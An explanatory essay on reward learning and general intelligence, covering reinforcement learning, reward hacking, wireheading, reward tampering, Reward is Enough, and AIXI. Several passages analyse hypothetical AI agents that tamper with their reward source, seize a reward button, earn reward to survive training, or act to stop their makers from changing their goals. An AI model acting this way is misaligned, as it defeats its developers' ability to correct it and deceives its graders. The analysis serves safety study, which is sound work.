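# Can a Reward-Maximising Learner Have Human-Level General Intelligence?

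## How learning from reward works

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error, guided by a number, called the reward, that scores how well it is doing. Engineers have used it to build programs that beat professional Go players and, more recently, to train AI systems that answer questions and write software. Researchers disagree about whether such a learner could reach human-level general intelligence. David Silver, Satinder Singh and colleagues propose in *Reward is Enough* that the pursuit of reward could account for every ability that people call intelligence. Critics answer that humans do not appear to serve a single fixed goal, and that reward may be better understood as something that shapes goals and can later change them.

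The answer bears on what a very capable AI would try to do, and on whether its makers could change that if they had got it wrong. At least one leading developer, Anthropic, plans for such mistakes. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the character the company intends for its Claude models, Askell and Carlsmith write that AI training "is still far from perfect", that a given version could turn out to have harmful values or mistaken views, and that people need to be able to find and correct such faults. If an AI used all its abilities to pursue reward, it might resist any correction that threatened that reward. If reward had only shaped its goals, it might be easier to redirect, or it might defend those goals.

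"General" here means competent across unfamiliar domains, and "human-level" means that this competence is comparable to a person's. A program that can only play Go does not qualify, however well it plays. *Reward is Enough* counts perceiving, remembering, planning and dealing with other agents among the abilities that make up intelligence, and a general learner would have to apply them to problems that nobody had prepared it for. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length survey of the field, distinguishes between coping with a new position inside a familiar video-game level and coping with a newly generated level, since a program may manage the first and still fail at the second. Human generality goes well beyond both, because a person can also learn something unrelated to the game, such as cooking. Whether the learner has human feelings is a separate question, which this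 definition leaves open. Askell and Carlsmith similarly describe at length how Claude should act and reason while leaving open whether it is conscious.

### The loop

Suppose a household robot has the job of putting rubbish in a bin. At each step, its camera and touch sensors supply an observation, such as a crisp packet on the floor with the bin two metres to the left. The robot's software picks an action, like rolling forward or closing the gripper. The room changes, and the software receives a new observation and a number, called the reward. Then the cycle repeats. Precup, in *Thoughts on Reinforcement Learning for AI*, describes the agent as learning everything from one such stream of observations, actions and rewards. No teacher points out the right action, so the agent has to try things and see how they turn out.

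The reward signal is the number the robot receives at each step, and the reward function is the rule that produces it. The robot's owner might choose the rule "plus one whenever an item of rubbish drops into the bin, otherwise zero" and fit a sensor and a counter in the lid to apply it. The owner can rewrite the rule, but the signal is a physical event in a circuit that can break or come under the robot's control.

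Diagrams often show the reward arriving from outside the agent, but this is a convention. In one of Murphy's two pictures, the environment sends the reward, while in the other the agent computes its own reward by comparing its internal state with its goal.

The robot's policy is its rule for choosing actions in each situation. A policy can be a simple lookup table or a large neural network, and it can involve chance. For example, a robot that sees a crisp packet might reach for it seven times in ten and roll on otherwise. The robot usually has only partial information. A camera image of a door might match several places in the house where different actions are needed, so a good policy uses the memory of earlier observations as well as the current one.

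### Return and value

Reinforcement learning aims at more than the next reward. A robot that went only by the next reward would never cross a room to fetch a can. The quantity to maximise is the return, the sum of future rewards with later ones counted for less. A discount factor between 0 and 1, written γ (gamma), sets how much less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Suppose each step lasts one minute and γ is 0.9. In the first minute the robot bins a wrapper, in the second it searches and finds nothing, and in the third it bins two cans. The return is 1 + (0.9 × 0) + (0.81 × 2) = 2.62. If the robot had binned the two cans first and the wrapper last, the return for the same three items would have been 2 + (0.9 × 0) + (0.81 × 1) = 2.81.

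Discounting keeps the sum finite when a task has no end, and it favours rewards that arrive sooner. Murphy calculates that at a γ of 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and 0.84 if it takes 17. γ can also be read as the chance that the task continues for one more step. On that reading, a γ of 0.95 means the task would last about twenty more steps on average, or two seconds for a robot that acts ten times a second. The choice of γ therefore strongly affects how far-sighted the agent's behaviour can be.

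The agent can't know the return until the rewards have come in, so most methods also have it learn a value function, which estimates the return it will get from a given situation if it keeps following its current policy. For example, standing beside the bin with a can in the gripper has a high value, even though the agent has received no reward so far.

The agent can improve these estimates before the task ends by adjusting each one towards the estimate that follows it. Suppose the robot is in the middle of the kitchen with a can, and its value function gives this situation a value of 0.50. One step later it is beside the bin. No reward has arrived yet, but the value function gives the new situation a value of 0.90, which becomes 0.81 after discounting by 0.9. The earlier estimate was therefore 0.31 too low. The learning rule raises it by a fraction of that difference, perhaps a tenth, to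 0.531. Researchers call this temporal-difference learning. Over many trips, high values spread backwards from the bin to the middle of the kitchen, and then to the spot where the can was lying.

### How reward changes a policy

Some methods learn a value for each action and then take the action with the highest value. Others, known as policy-gradient methods, adjust the policy directly. The robot acts and receives rewards, and the learning algorithm compares the return with the value function's prediction. If the return is higher than predicted, the algorithm slightly changes the numbers in the policy's neural network to make the actions just taken more likely in similar situations, and if it is lower, the algorithm makes them less likely. Each attempt changes the network very little, and its result often depends partly on luck, so training takes a great many attempts.

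The robot can't earn reward from an action it never tries, so its policy needs some variety. A common method is to choose the best action found so far most of the time and pick at random the rest of the time. If there are two possible actions and the robot picks at random one time in ten, it takes the best one found so far 95 per cent of the time and the other 5 per cent. This method works badly when rewards are rare. A robot that starts with random motor commands could move about for days before a can fell into the bin by accident.

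The robot doesn't need to know how kitchens work to learn this way. This is model-free learning, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes as learning the best actions directly from interaction, without an extra model of the environment. In model-based learning, the agent also learns to predict the outcome and reward of each action, and uses these predictions to plan.

Model-free and model-based robots respond differently to change. If the owner moves the bin into the hall, a model-free robot carries cans to the old corner, gets no reward, and loses the habit over many trips. A model-based robot that has seen the bin in the hall can correct its map and work out a new route before it moves. If the owner now wants bottles in a crate, a robot with a good model of the house can start planning as soon as it has the new reward function, while a model-free robot has to gather fresh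 experience of what earns reward.

Murphy favours model-based methods because the alternatives may need a very large number of interactions, which are hard to collect outside a simulator. But a model takes effort to learn, and a plan based on a wrong model can fail badly. Many systems mix the two approaches. Precup points out that "planning" can mean using a model to look ahead and reconsider the current decision, or using it to revise value estimates. Dyna, an influential design that Richard Sutton published in 1991, does the latter.

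### How developers train language models

Today's leading AI systems are language models, and developers train them in two stages. In pre-training, a neural network learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) across a very large body of text. In post-training, developers train the network further, to a large extent on reward. OpenAI's launch page for *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) lists both pre-training and reinforcement learning among the sources of the model's abilities. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that OpenAI's reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning to produce a long chain of thought before they answer, and in the process learn to try different strategies and recognise their own mistakes. Anthropic describes the second stage for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 more broadly, as "substantial post-training and fine-tuning" meant to produce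 an assistant with the values in Claude's constitution.

The bin robot's loop also applies to language models. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) treats the language model as the policy and each token as an action. The situation is the user's prompt plus what the model has written so far. When the response is complete, the reward comes from a reward model, a separate network that developers train to score responses. For some questions, a short program can do the scoring instead. One problem from a 2025 mathematics competition asks how many pairs of whole numbers x and y between −100 and 100 satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The left side factors into (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y). The first factor gives 67 pairs and the second gives 51, but both include (0, 0), so the total is 117. The program can give a reward of 1 to any response that ends in 117 and 0 to all others, without checking the reasoning.

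That problem comes from *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), whose experiments vary the three things this stage needs: a base model from pre-training, a reward function and a set of prompts. In one set-up, the researchers first taught a base model to produce a chosen quotation in 20 per cent of its samples and random lines of film dialogue in the rest, so they could control how common a behaviour was before training with reward began. Reward can strengthen only what the model already does at least occasionally, so the starting frequency matters for the same reason that exploration matters to the robot.

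Pre-training also makes it hard to attribute the finished system's abilities to reward. GPT-6 Astra scores 98 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, and 99.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules the player has to discover. These results count towards generality in the sense defined above, but they cannot show that reward alone would have been enough, because the model had learned from a vast amount of human writing before its training on reward began.

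### What training selects for and what the agent pursues

A learning algorithm strengthens whatever behaviour brought in reward, whether or not the designers intended it. Reward hacking means getting high reward in a way the designers did not intend. The bin robot might repeatedly tip the bin over and put the same cans back in. Murphy's example is a football-playing agent that gets a bonus for touching the ball and might learn to touch it over and over instead of trying to win. A mathematical remedy in that case is to tie the bonus to changes in how promising the situation is, so that leaving the ball cancels the bonus for reaching it. Wireheading means seizing or stimulating the source of reward instead of doing the task the reward was meant to encourage. The robot would be wireheading if it got into the counter in the lid and raised the number without putting in any cans.

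Training selects for policies that score well, but agents with quite different learned objectives can earn the same score, so a high score does not reveal what an agent is steering towards. Suppose two robots have each spent a year in identical kitchens. One steers towards rubbish being in the bin. The other steers towards a rising counter, and bins rubbish because a sensor in the lid then raises the counter. In an ordinary week they behave identically and earn the same reward. If the sensor fails, the first robot carries on as before, while the second stops work or tries to repair the sensor. A third robot might have nothing worth calling an objective, only a set of habits for dealing with crinkly things on floors, and it would also have scored well all year.

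*Physics of RL*, a mathematical study of training, separates reward-seeking reasoning in language models from behaviour that achieves high reward without any thought of it. Experiments are needed to find out which of the two a given training run produces. Reinforcement learning constantly pushes a model towards outputs that a grader scores highly, but *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) treats it as a separate hypothesis that the model comes to seek the grader's approval. To test this, the researchers took four saved versions of OpenAI's o3 model, from early to late in a single training run, and checked whether the later versions responded more strongly to what they believed about the grader.

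## What "reward maximiser" and "changeable pointer" mean

Two robots can earn the same reward all year while pursuing different goals, so calling them both reward maximisers doesn't specify what either one is pursuing. People use the phrase in at least four ways, and an argument about reward and intelligence can go wrong if it switches from one meaning to another.

### Four senses of "reward maximiser"

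Sometimes the phrase refers to a training algorithm that favours reward, such as a policy-gradient method. These methods change the policy's network, but the network doesn't need to contain any notion of reward. Developers can also switch the algorithm off when training ends, and the robot then runs on its policy alone.

An agent can also count as a reward maximiser because its behaviour earns the most reward possible under a particular reward function in a particular environment. In a simple enough environment, a lookup table could qualify. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an analysis of which motives training tends to strengthen, describes three kinds of agent that could earn the most reward. The first seeks reward. The second has a long-term goal of its own and earns reward so that it will survive training and have influence once it is in use. The third has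 a mix of motives, many of them active only in some contexts, which together produce the best-scoring behaviour.

A reward planner chooses its actions using its own model of what earns reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines reward-seeking as a model representing its grader and adjusting its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. In one of the paper's examples, a model was asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of metadata described a grader that rewarded even ones. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4. The definition leaves open whether a model seeks the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification.

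*Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* contrasts agents whose designers built planning in with model-free learners, which may or may not develop planning. If they do, that planning may or may not aim at what the reward function scores. A contributor to the online discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target* describes two networks trained with the same algorithm, only one of which learns to track where the reward is. The first is a simple network with no input, which learns that the left of two levers gives reward. If the experimenter then swaps the levers, it keeps choosing left, and further training may take a long time to undo the habit. The second has a memory and receives the history of its rewards. After a swap, it tries the unrewarded lever perhaps five times and then changes to the other without further training.

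Finally, an agent might value the reward signal itself. The AI safety researcher Alex Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it earns a lot of reward and also reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward. The bin robot would show this preference if it reliably chose a filthy kitchen with its reward counter rising over a clean kitchen with the counter stopped. Because the definition depends only on behaviour, an agent can meet it without explicitly representing reward.

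For the same reason, the test can't fully show why an agent prefers reward. A robot that wanted a high count only so that its makers would leave it alone might make the same choices as one that wanted a high count for its own sake. To tell them apart, an experimenter would need a case in which the robot knew that the count could no longer protect it. Which number the agent wants also matters. *The behavioral selection model* points out that the reward stored in a log file can differ from the reward used in training. An agent that wants a high number in the log file can get it by editing only that file, but training does not then reinforce the editing.

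### What could be the changeable pointer

A changeable pointer specifies what an agent is to pursue, and it can be changed to specify something else. At least three parts of a reward-trained system could fit this description.

The reward signal is a changeable pointer if the agent wants "whatever is rewarded". *Reward button alignment* describes a scenario in which programmers connect an AI's reward to a physical button and press it a few times, until the AI strongly wants them to press it again. They can then set the AI any task by announcing what they will press the button for, such as a working app or a better solar cell. Each announcement changes the AI's task without retraining it or changing what it wants. The article calls this a terrible plan, because a sufficiently capable AI would try to seize the button.

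The reward function is another kind of pointer, and it points to whatever it scores highly. A designer can replace it, a user can alter it through feedback, and hunger or fullness can change what a body finds rewarding. Replacing the function does not in itself change the agent, which has to learn from the new rewards or find out about the new function some other way.

The learned objective, which is what the trained agent itself pursues, is a pointer inside the agent. Developers usually can't replace it by editing a line of code, so they have to train the agent further, which may not produce the objective they intended.

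The difference between these cases depends partly on whether the agent wants a particular thing or whatever fits a description. Suppose two party members both intend to vote for Jones. One wants to vote for the party's candidate, whoever that is, and the other wants to vote for Jones in particular. If the party replaces Jones with Patel, learning this is enough to switch the first member's vote to Patel, but not the second's.

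Arbital's *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* applies the same distinction to training. One person places objects on a pedestal in front of an AI's camera, and another presses a button on seeing a strawberry there. The trainers want the AI to learn to put strawberries on the pedestal, but it could instead learn to produce whatever gets the button pressed, such as a convincing plastic strawberry or a small robot that presses the button. Experiments would not correct the AI, because the plastic strawberry does get the button pressed. "Whatever gets the button pressed" even fits the training examples slightly better than "strawberry", because it also covers any mistakes, such as the person pressing the button when a scarf is on the pedestal.

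Learning the description can also keep an agent correctable, even if it sounds dangerous. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), which studies trained systems that pursue objectives of their own, distinguishes two ways such a system can be reliably aligned with its training objective. It can have internalised the objective, or it can have a goal that "points to" its own model of the objective. The two kinds of system may behave alike as long as the training objective stays the same. If the developers change the objective, a system with the pointing goal has a reason to follow the change as soon as it learns of it, while a system that has internalised the old objective does not.

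The word "goal" is similarly ambiguous. It can mean a target state, which is a state of the world the agent acts to bring about, such as an empty floor and a full bin. It can also mean a success metric, which is a quantity that measures how good a state is, such as the output of the reward function. Agents typically acquire target states by learning which ones score well on a success metric, and they can acquire new ones while the metric stays the same. A person who switches cafés for better coffee has a new target state, but may still judge coffee by the same standard.

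### When the makers change the rule

Suppose the robot's makers now want it to sort rubbish as well as bin it. Until tonight, the counter has added 1 for every item in any bin. From tomorrow, it will add 2 for every item in the correct bin and nothing for an item in the wrong one. The robot can bin 100 items a day, 40 of them correctly, if it drops everything into the nearest bin, or 60 a day, all correctly, if it sorts them.

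On the first day, the training algorithm works exactly as it did before. If the makers have left it running, it uses the new rewards to adjust the policy towards whatever earned more. After long retraining, it still reinforces whatever earns more reward, and if all has gone well, it has produced a robot that sorts.

Yesterday's top-scoring robot drops everything into the nearest bin and scores 80, when it could have scored 120 by sorting. The robot hasn't changed, but it is no longer the top scorer. Retraining may be slow at first, because the old habit still earns reward 40 per cent of the time and the robot has to try the other bin occasionally to discover that cans earn reward there. Long retraining would probably make it the top scorer again, but we still couldn't tell its objective from its score.

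A reward planner's behaviour on the first day after the rule changes depends on what it knows. If it has read the makers' notice and believes it, it sorts from the first item, before sorting has earned it any reward. If it doesn't know about the change, it fills the nearest bin until enough items have earned no reward to correct its model. It would also act on a false notice. If the makers announced the new rule but forgot to install it, the planner would sort 60 items and earn 60, while a robot that had never heard the announcement would earn 100. So a reward planner need not be a top scorer. After long retraining it sorts, though it may no longer do much planning, since a learned habit takes less computation.

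The reward optimiser sorts on the first day if it knows the new rule and sorting is the best way to raise the counter. If it can get into the lid, it leaves the rubbish on the floor and raises the count directly, as it would have done under the old rule. Long retraining on sorting might never change this, because a robot that sorts to raise the counter gets as much reward as one that cares about sorting. Removing the counter might not change it either, at least not immediately. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which treats trained agents as aiming at reward, argues that such an agent keeps acting for the rewards it has come to expect, even if they never arrive once it is in use.

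If a planning agent learns of the change the night before, it also matters which rule it plans by. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a case like this in a small grid world, where an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designers want diamonds, but the initial rule mistakenly pays for rocks. A visit to the user corrects the rule, and the agent can also reach the settings and alter them itself. A standard agent maximises the total reward it will actually observe:

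Σ R(Sₜ; Θₜ)

Here Sₜ is the state of the world at step t, and Θₜ is the reward rule in force at that step. The best plan for this agent is to change the settings so that rocks and diamonds both pay, and then collect both. Another design judges the whole future by the rule in force at the moment of choice, k:

Σ R(Sₜ; Θₖ)

Everitt and colleagues show that the outcome of this design depends on whether the agent's plans account for how a new rule would change its later behaviour. If they do, the agent avoids the user and gathers rocks. If it instead plans as though it would always act on its current rule, it has no reason to avoid the correction or touch the settings, and it gathers diamonds as the designers intended.

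In the bin robot example, a standard agent would welcome the new rule because its reward would rise from 100 to 120 a day. It would do better still by making the counter give 2 for every item in any bin, for a reward of 200 a day. A second agent, which judges by today's rule and foresees the effects of the change, would expect to bin only 60 items a day from tomorrow. By today's rule that is worth 60 instead of 100, so it has a reason to stop the makers. A third agent, which judges by today's rule without that foresight, would let them install the new rule and start sorting in the morning. All three agents maximise reward in some sense, but they differ on whether the makers should be allowed to change it.

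### The central argument

One argument against the possibility of a reward-maximising general intelligence runs as follows:

1. A reward maximiser subordinates everything it does to one fixed target.
2. Human-level intelligence works with goals that depend on context and that people revise.
3. What reward points to can change, and learning overwrites earlier objectives.
4. An agent so changeable has no fixed target.

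The conclusion is that no reward maximiser has human-like intelligence.

Each of the first three premises has some support. *Reward is Enough* holds that all of an animal's or a person's abilities "subserve a singular goal", maximising its reward. Bailey (2025), in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, observes that the rewards behind behaviour are hard to identify in complex surroundings, partly because goals arise from within and change with the environment. Bailey adds that a fixed reward function can limit an agent's ability to adapt.

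"Fixed target" can mean the pointer or what it points to, and neither reading makes premises 1 and 4 both true of the reward optimiser. The robot sought a rising counter on both days, and pursued first binned rubbish and then sorted rubbish as a way to get it. If its target is the rising counter, premise 1 is true and premise 4 is false, because the target did not change when the makers changed the rule. If its target is whatever currently raises the counter, premise 4 is true and premise 1 is false. In Everitt and colleagues' notation, the rule Θₜ can change at every step while the standard agent keeps adding up the rewards the current rule gives.

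Premise 2 does not settle the matter, because a single fixed desire can produce many changing goals. A freelancer who cared only about money might design a website in March and translate a cookbook in April, and drop either project if the client stopped paying. To an observer, the freelancer's goals would seem to depend on context and change often.

Premise 1 also fits some of the four senses much better than others. It describes a reward optimiser well, but a top scorer may have many motives, none of which overrides the rest, and a training algorithm has no abilities of its own to subordinate to anything. Showing that a system was trained by reward, or that it scores well, is therefore not enough to show that premise 1 applies to it.

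In *Evidentialism about Reward*, the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2026) suggests that people may have a fixed target beneath their changing wants. On this account, reward signals are evidence about a quantity called basic value, roughly as signals from the eye are evidence about distance. The mind always tries to obtain basic value, but its estimates of how much of it things offer keep changing. For example, someone may want a doughnut less after reading that it contains 600 calories, even though no new reward signal has arrived. If this is right, changes in human goals do not show that humans lack a fixed target. But de Font-Reaulx defines basic value only by its role in regulating motivation, so it is hard to say what human behaviour would count as evidence against the account.

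A defender could repair the argument by strengthening premise 2. On the stronger version, people can revise even the goals that all their other goals serve, and they do so by thinking, whereas the robot's objective changes only when its makers retrain it. They could retrain it many times without the robot ever questioning its objective. The repaired argument no longer equivocates, but its defender needs evidence that people do revise their goals at that level, and a reason to think that general competence depends on their doing so.

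### Impossible, unnecessary or unlikely

Even a sound version of the argument could support conclusions of very different strength. The strongest is that a reward maximiser with human-level general intelligence is impossible. *Reward is not enough* (2022) comes close to this when it calls reinforcement learning an incomplete framework for natural and artificial intelligence, and denies that the complexities of intelligent behaviour are secondary complications on top of reward maximisation. But an incomplete framework for intelligence doesn't imply that no reward maximiser could be intelligent. Armstrong, writing at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argues that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist, both as theoretical constructions too impractical to build and as physically possible machines. If so, one of those goals could be making a counter go up. Anyone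 who still held the strongest conclusion would have to require that an agent's goals work as a person's do, which is stricter than requiring human-level competence.

A weaker conclusion is that general intelligence does not need a single reward target. One example would establish this, and humans are one if the stronger form of premise 2 is true of them. This conclusion is compatible with the main claim of *Reward is Enough*, since maximising reward could be enough to produce general intelligence without being the only way to produce it.

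The remaining conclusion is that reward maximisers, in the sense of agents that plan for reward or value it, are possible but unlikely to come out of training. Turner argues for a version of this. Whether it is true depends on how training works and what developers train with, so neither a thought experiment nor a single human example can settle it. *The behavioral selection model* gives a reason to expect reward-seeking from varied training. A patchwork of narrow motives does badly on an unfamiliar task that none of them fits, and training then strengthens motives that apply more widely. The same analysis allows that a patchwork could do nearly as well if developers used only a few kinds of reward function.

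Developers might also produce such an agent on purpose. *Reward button alignment* argues that this would be comparatively easy with a brain-like AI, because a button press is conspicuous and comes immediately before the reward, and a few presses would be enough. One reader objected that people addicted to a drug often want to stop wanting it, and that a clever AI might likewise treat its craving for the button as foreign and try to remove it. The author replied that addicts have many other drives that compete with the drug, and that the plan involves switching those off in the AI first. This reply implies that the agent would keep wanting its reward only because its developers had switched off its competing drives.

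## The claim that maximising reward is enough for general intelligence

A button press might make an AI want reward without making it more capable. *Reward is Enough* (Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, 2021) addresses where the capability could come from. They hypothesise that intelligence and its associated abilities serve the maximisation of reward by an agent acting in its environment. The hypothesis is about behaviour that earns a great deal of reward, whatever the agent wants.

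"Reward is enough" gives the example of a squirrel that acts to keep its hunger down. To do this well, the squirrel has to tell good nuts from bad ones, handle them, choose where to bury them and remember where they are. It also has to bluff about the locations so that other animals don't steal the nuts. Another example is a kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness, as judged by a person who inspects the kitchen now and then. The robot has to recognise dirty utensils and remember where they belong, but it would also do better if it could follow a conversation well enough to predict the next mess, or persuade small children to make less mess.

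The hypothesis holds that the abilities of general intelligence appear even when an agent is rewarded for something else. This is a stronger claim than that a designer could, in principle, produce almost any behaviour by rewarding it directly, for instance by rewarding an agent for labelling objects correctly. Suppose an agent gets +1 each time it collects a round pebble. At first it needs to recognise pebbles and find its way to a beach. To keep improving, it might have to learn how tides move pebbles, persuade people to help, drive vehicles, quarry and shape stone, and eventually run a company. Silver and colleagues conclude that the choice of reward may matter rather little, since many different rewards would require much the same abilities.

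### From a rich environment to general ability

The argument depends on a rich environment, one too varied and complicated for simple tricks to keep working. An agent that sees well there avoids more harm, and it also learns when to look carefully. Mistaking a crocodile for a log may matter much more to an agent in the water than to one on the bank, and a standard image-labelling test does not capture that difference.

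Social skills help an agent get more reward when other agents are present. Game theorists often define good play as an equilibrium, in which no player could gain by changing strategy alone. *Reward is Enough* points out that a reward maximiser can do better than an equilibrium strategy against opponents who make mistakes, because it can learn which mistakes they make. Language also helps an agent get more reward. An agent that understands a shouted warning escapes injury, and one that can negotiate may get food it could not have found by itself.

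The same reasoning applies to generalisation. An animal that eats fruit may come to a new tree every day, and it may be injured or live through a drought. It meets so many different situations in one life that it can't do well without using what it learned in earlier ones. Silver and colleagues therefore think that a single reward in a single complex environment could produce general intelligence, without a designer setting a long list of separate tasks.

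The argument has three steps. First, earning the highest reward in a rich environment requires many abilities. Second, any behaviour that earns the highest reward therefore shows those abilities. Third, a sufficiently good learner would find such behaviour by trial and error. The second step follows from the first, but the first is a factual claim about environments, and it is easy to imagine exceptions. The pebble collector might set up a machine in a quarry that makes thousands of round pebbles a day, and never need to speak to anyone. Its reward would be below the maximum, but it might continue this way for a very long time.

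The third step is a conjecture about learners, and the paper leaves most of it unresolved. It doesn't guarantee how much experience a learner would need, and it acknowledges that the necessary algorithms may not exist yet and that learning would fail in some constructed environments. It also accepts that a learner needs some knowledge from the start, since a newborn gazelle, for example, may have to run from a lion before it has learned anything about lions.

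The main evidence in *Reward is Enough* is AlphaZero, a program that learned Go from a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, with no other rewards. Earlier researchers had treated openings, tactics and endgames as separate problems. AlphaZero learned all of them from the one reward, and the same method worked for chess. But a board game is a limited environment, and McGill University lecture slides on the paper, which have the same title, say that most environments used in reinforcement learning research are definitely not rich enough. The slides suggest "Interaction + Goals are enough" as a better title, and describe maximising reward efficiently as the remaining challenge.

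### A formal measure of general intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had already put the link between reward and general intelligence into mathematical form. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and measure it as follows:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The symbol π (pi) stands for the agent, treated as a rule that gives the next action based on everything that has happened so far. An environment, μ (mu), is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. The sum runs over every environment that a computer program could describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1. Because of this cap, the formula needs no discount factor.

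K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment, so it is small for simple environments and large for complicated ones. Each extra bit halves the weight 2^(−K(μ)). An environment whose shortest program is 10 bits long has a weight of 1/1,024, and one whose shortest program is 20 bits long has a weight of about one in a million. The result, Υ (upsilon), is the agent's universal intelligence.

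The weights favour breadth. An agent that gets half the available reward in the 10-bit environment adds about 500 times as much to its overall score as a specialist that gets all the reward in the 20-bit one. Legg and Hutter therefore rate Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which scores very well at chess and badly almost everywhere else, below a simple program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations. The simple program can learn a little in a great many environments.

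Looking ahead also raises the score. In one of their environments, an agent at the foot of a playground slide can rest for a small reward or climb for none. After climbing, it slides down for a larger reward. Over the first two steps, resting twice earns about 0.05, while climbing and sliding earns 0.25. An agent that considers only the next reward never chooses to climb.

Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, argues that a definition of intelligence based on reward is poorly suited to comparing people with machines, because a person playing a puzzle game may care more about enjoying it than about the score. Chen also objects that the definition favours greedy agents over those that wait for a larger reward. That objection fails against Legg and Hutter's definition, which adds up rewards over the whole future, as the slide shows.

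### AIXI, the ideal reward maximiser

AIXI, which Hutter introduced in 2000, is the theoretical agent with the highest possible Υ. It starts by assuming that it could be in any computable environment, and that simpler environments are more probable. After each step, it rules out or lowers the probability of environments that fit badly with what has happened. It then considers every possible course of action and its consequences in all the remaining environments, and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. It explores when it expects the information to increase that reward.

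AIXI doesn't know in advance what it will be rewarded for. As *Quantum AIXI* (2025) sets out, the environment returns an observation and a reward at each step, so AIXI has to learn about the reward the same way it learns about everything else. Suppose it is choosing between a 10-bit description of a beach, in which every grey pebble gives a reward, and a 12-bit description, in which every round pebble does. At first AIXI considers the 10-bit description four times as likely. If it then picks up a jagged grey pebble and gets no reward, it rules out that description and starts looking for round pebbles.

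A beach where round pebbles earn reward until noon and shells earn it afterwards is also a computable environment, with a somewhat longer program. If the pebbles stop earning reward at noon, AIXI switches to shells as soon as that program becomes the best explanation. Legg and Hutter therefore call the agent's goal fixed in a narrow sense and flexible in a broad one. AIXI always maximises reward, but what earns reward differs between environments and can change within one, as it did for the bin robot, so the fixed goal does not stop AIXI from being general.

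AIXI is general by construction, but nobody can build it. No program can compute K for every environment, and even if K were known, the planning would be far too slow. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues to which Legg and Hutter contributed, describes algorithms that approximate AIXI and improve with more computing power, though these remain impractical. Genewein and colleagues also point out that AIXI considers only computable environments, which excludes AIXI itself. The original AIXI therefore can't represent itself as part of the world, although later versions of the theory address this.

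Hutter and Jan Leike showed in 2015 that badly chosen initial probabilities can make even the ideal agent, AIXI, perform badly. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes their example, a "dogmatic prior" under which the agent is nearly sure that any departure from some arbitrary routine will bring zero reward forever. The agent may never discover that it is wrong, because it would have to depart from the routine to do so. Planning with a model of the world may be optional, however. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) describes a counterpart to AIXI that predicts the return directly from the history of actions and outcomes.

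AIXI is a serious difficulty for the view that a general reward maximiser is a contradiction in terms. But it is little evidence about whether a learner with a finite computer and a finite life could come close to its performance. The agents in *Reward is Enough* have both limits and have to act in real time.

### Is the argument circular?

The psychologist and AI researcher Herbert Roitblat accuses Silver and colleagues of arguing in a circle. In TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence*, he says they define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, measure success at goals by reward, and then offer reward maximisation as the explanation of intelligence. Roitblat compares this to the explanation given by the would-be doctor in Molière's *The Imaginary Invalid*, that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

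The charge is fair for general intelligence, which the paper defines as flexibly achieving a variety of goals. It is also fair for Υ if anyone takes AIXI's top score as evidence that reward produces intelligence, because Υ is an average of rewards. The charge is much weaker for particular abilities. We can tell whether an agent understands English without knowing what it was rewarded for, so the claim that an agent rewarded for collecting pebbles would learn English could turn out to be false.

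But the claim would be hard to refute in practice. If the pebble collector never learned English, a defender could say that its environment was too poor or that the learner was not powerful enough. The paper refers to "sufficiently powerful" agents but gives no way to measure power, so there is no agreed point at which an agent's failure would count against the claim.

Roitblat also argues that reward can only select from options the learner already has. For example, a mouse thrown into a cave does not learn to fly and use sonar like a bat. AlphaZero's designers gave it the rules, a way to search through possible moves, and a network that could only judge board positions, so it did not have to discover that it was playing a game or that players take turns.

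A reader replied to the article that nobody in this debate believes in a completely blank slate, and the gazelle example supports this. Another reply is that an agent whose actions are keystrokes can already, in a sense, write every program and every proof, since each is a sequence of keys. Reward that strengthens useful short sequences may let the agent build longer ones from them, as AlphaZero built openings that no designer had supplied. Roitblat's point then becomes a question of how long the search would take.

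### Behaviourism and economic man

In *Reward is not enough*, Vacslav Glukhov, a researcher at JPMorgan Chase, sees the hypothesis as a return to two older ideas. The first is behaviourism, which explained what animals and people do by their history of reward and punishment. Silver and colleagues distinguish their view from it by allowing the agent to build up an internal state, such as a memory or a map. Glukhov answers that even B. F. Skinner, the most radical behaviourist, did not deny that such states exist. The second idea is economic man, an imaginary person who always acts to become richer. Glukhov objects that a typical innovator can expect to gain little or nothing, and that many criminals would earn more over a lifetime by honest work.

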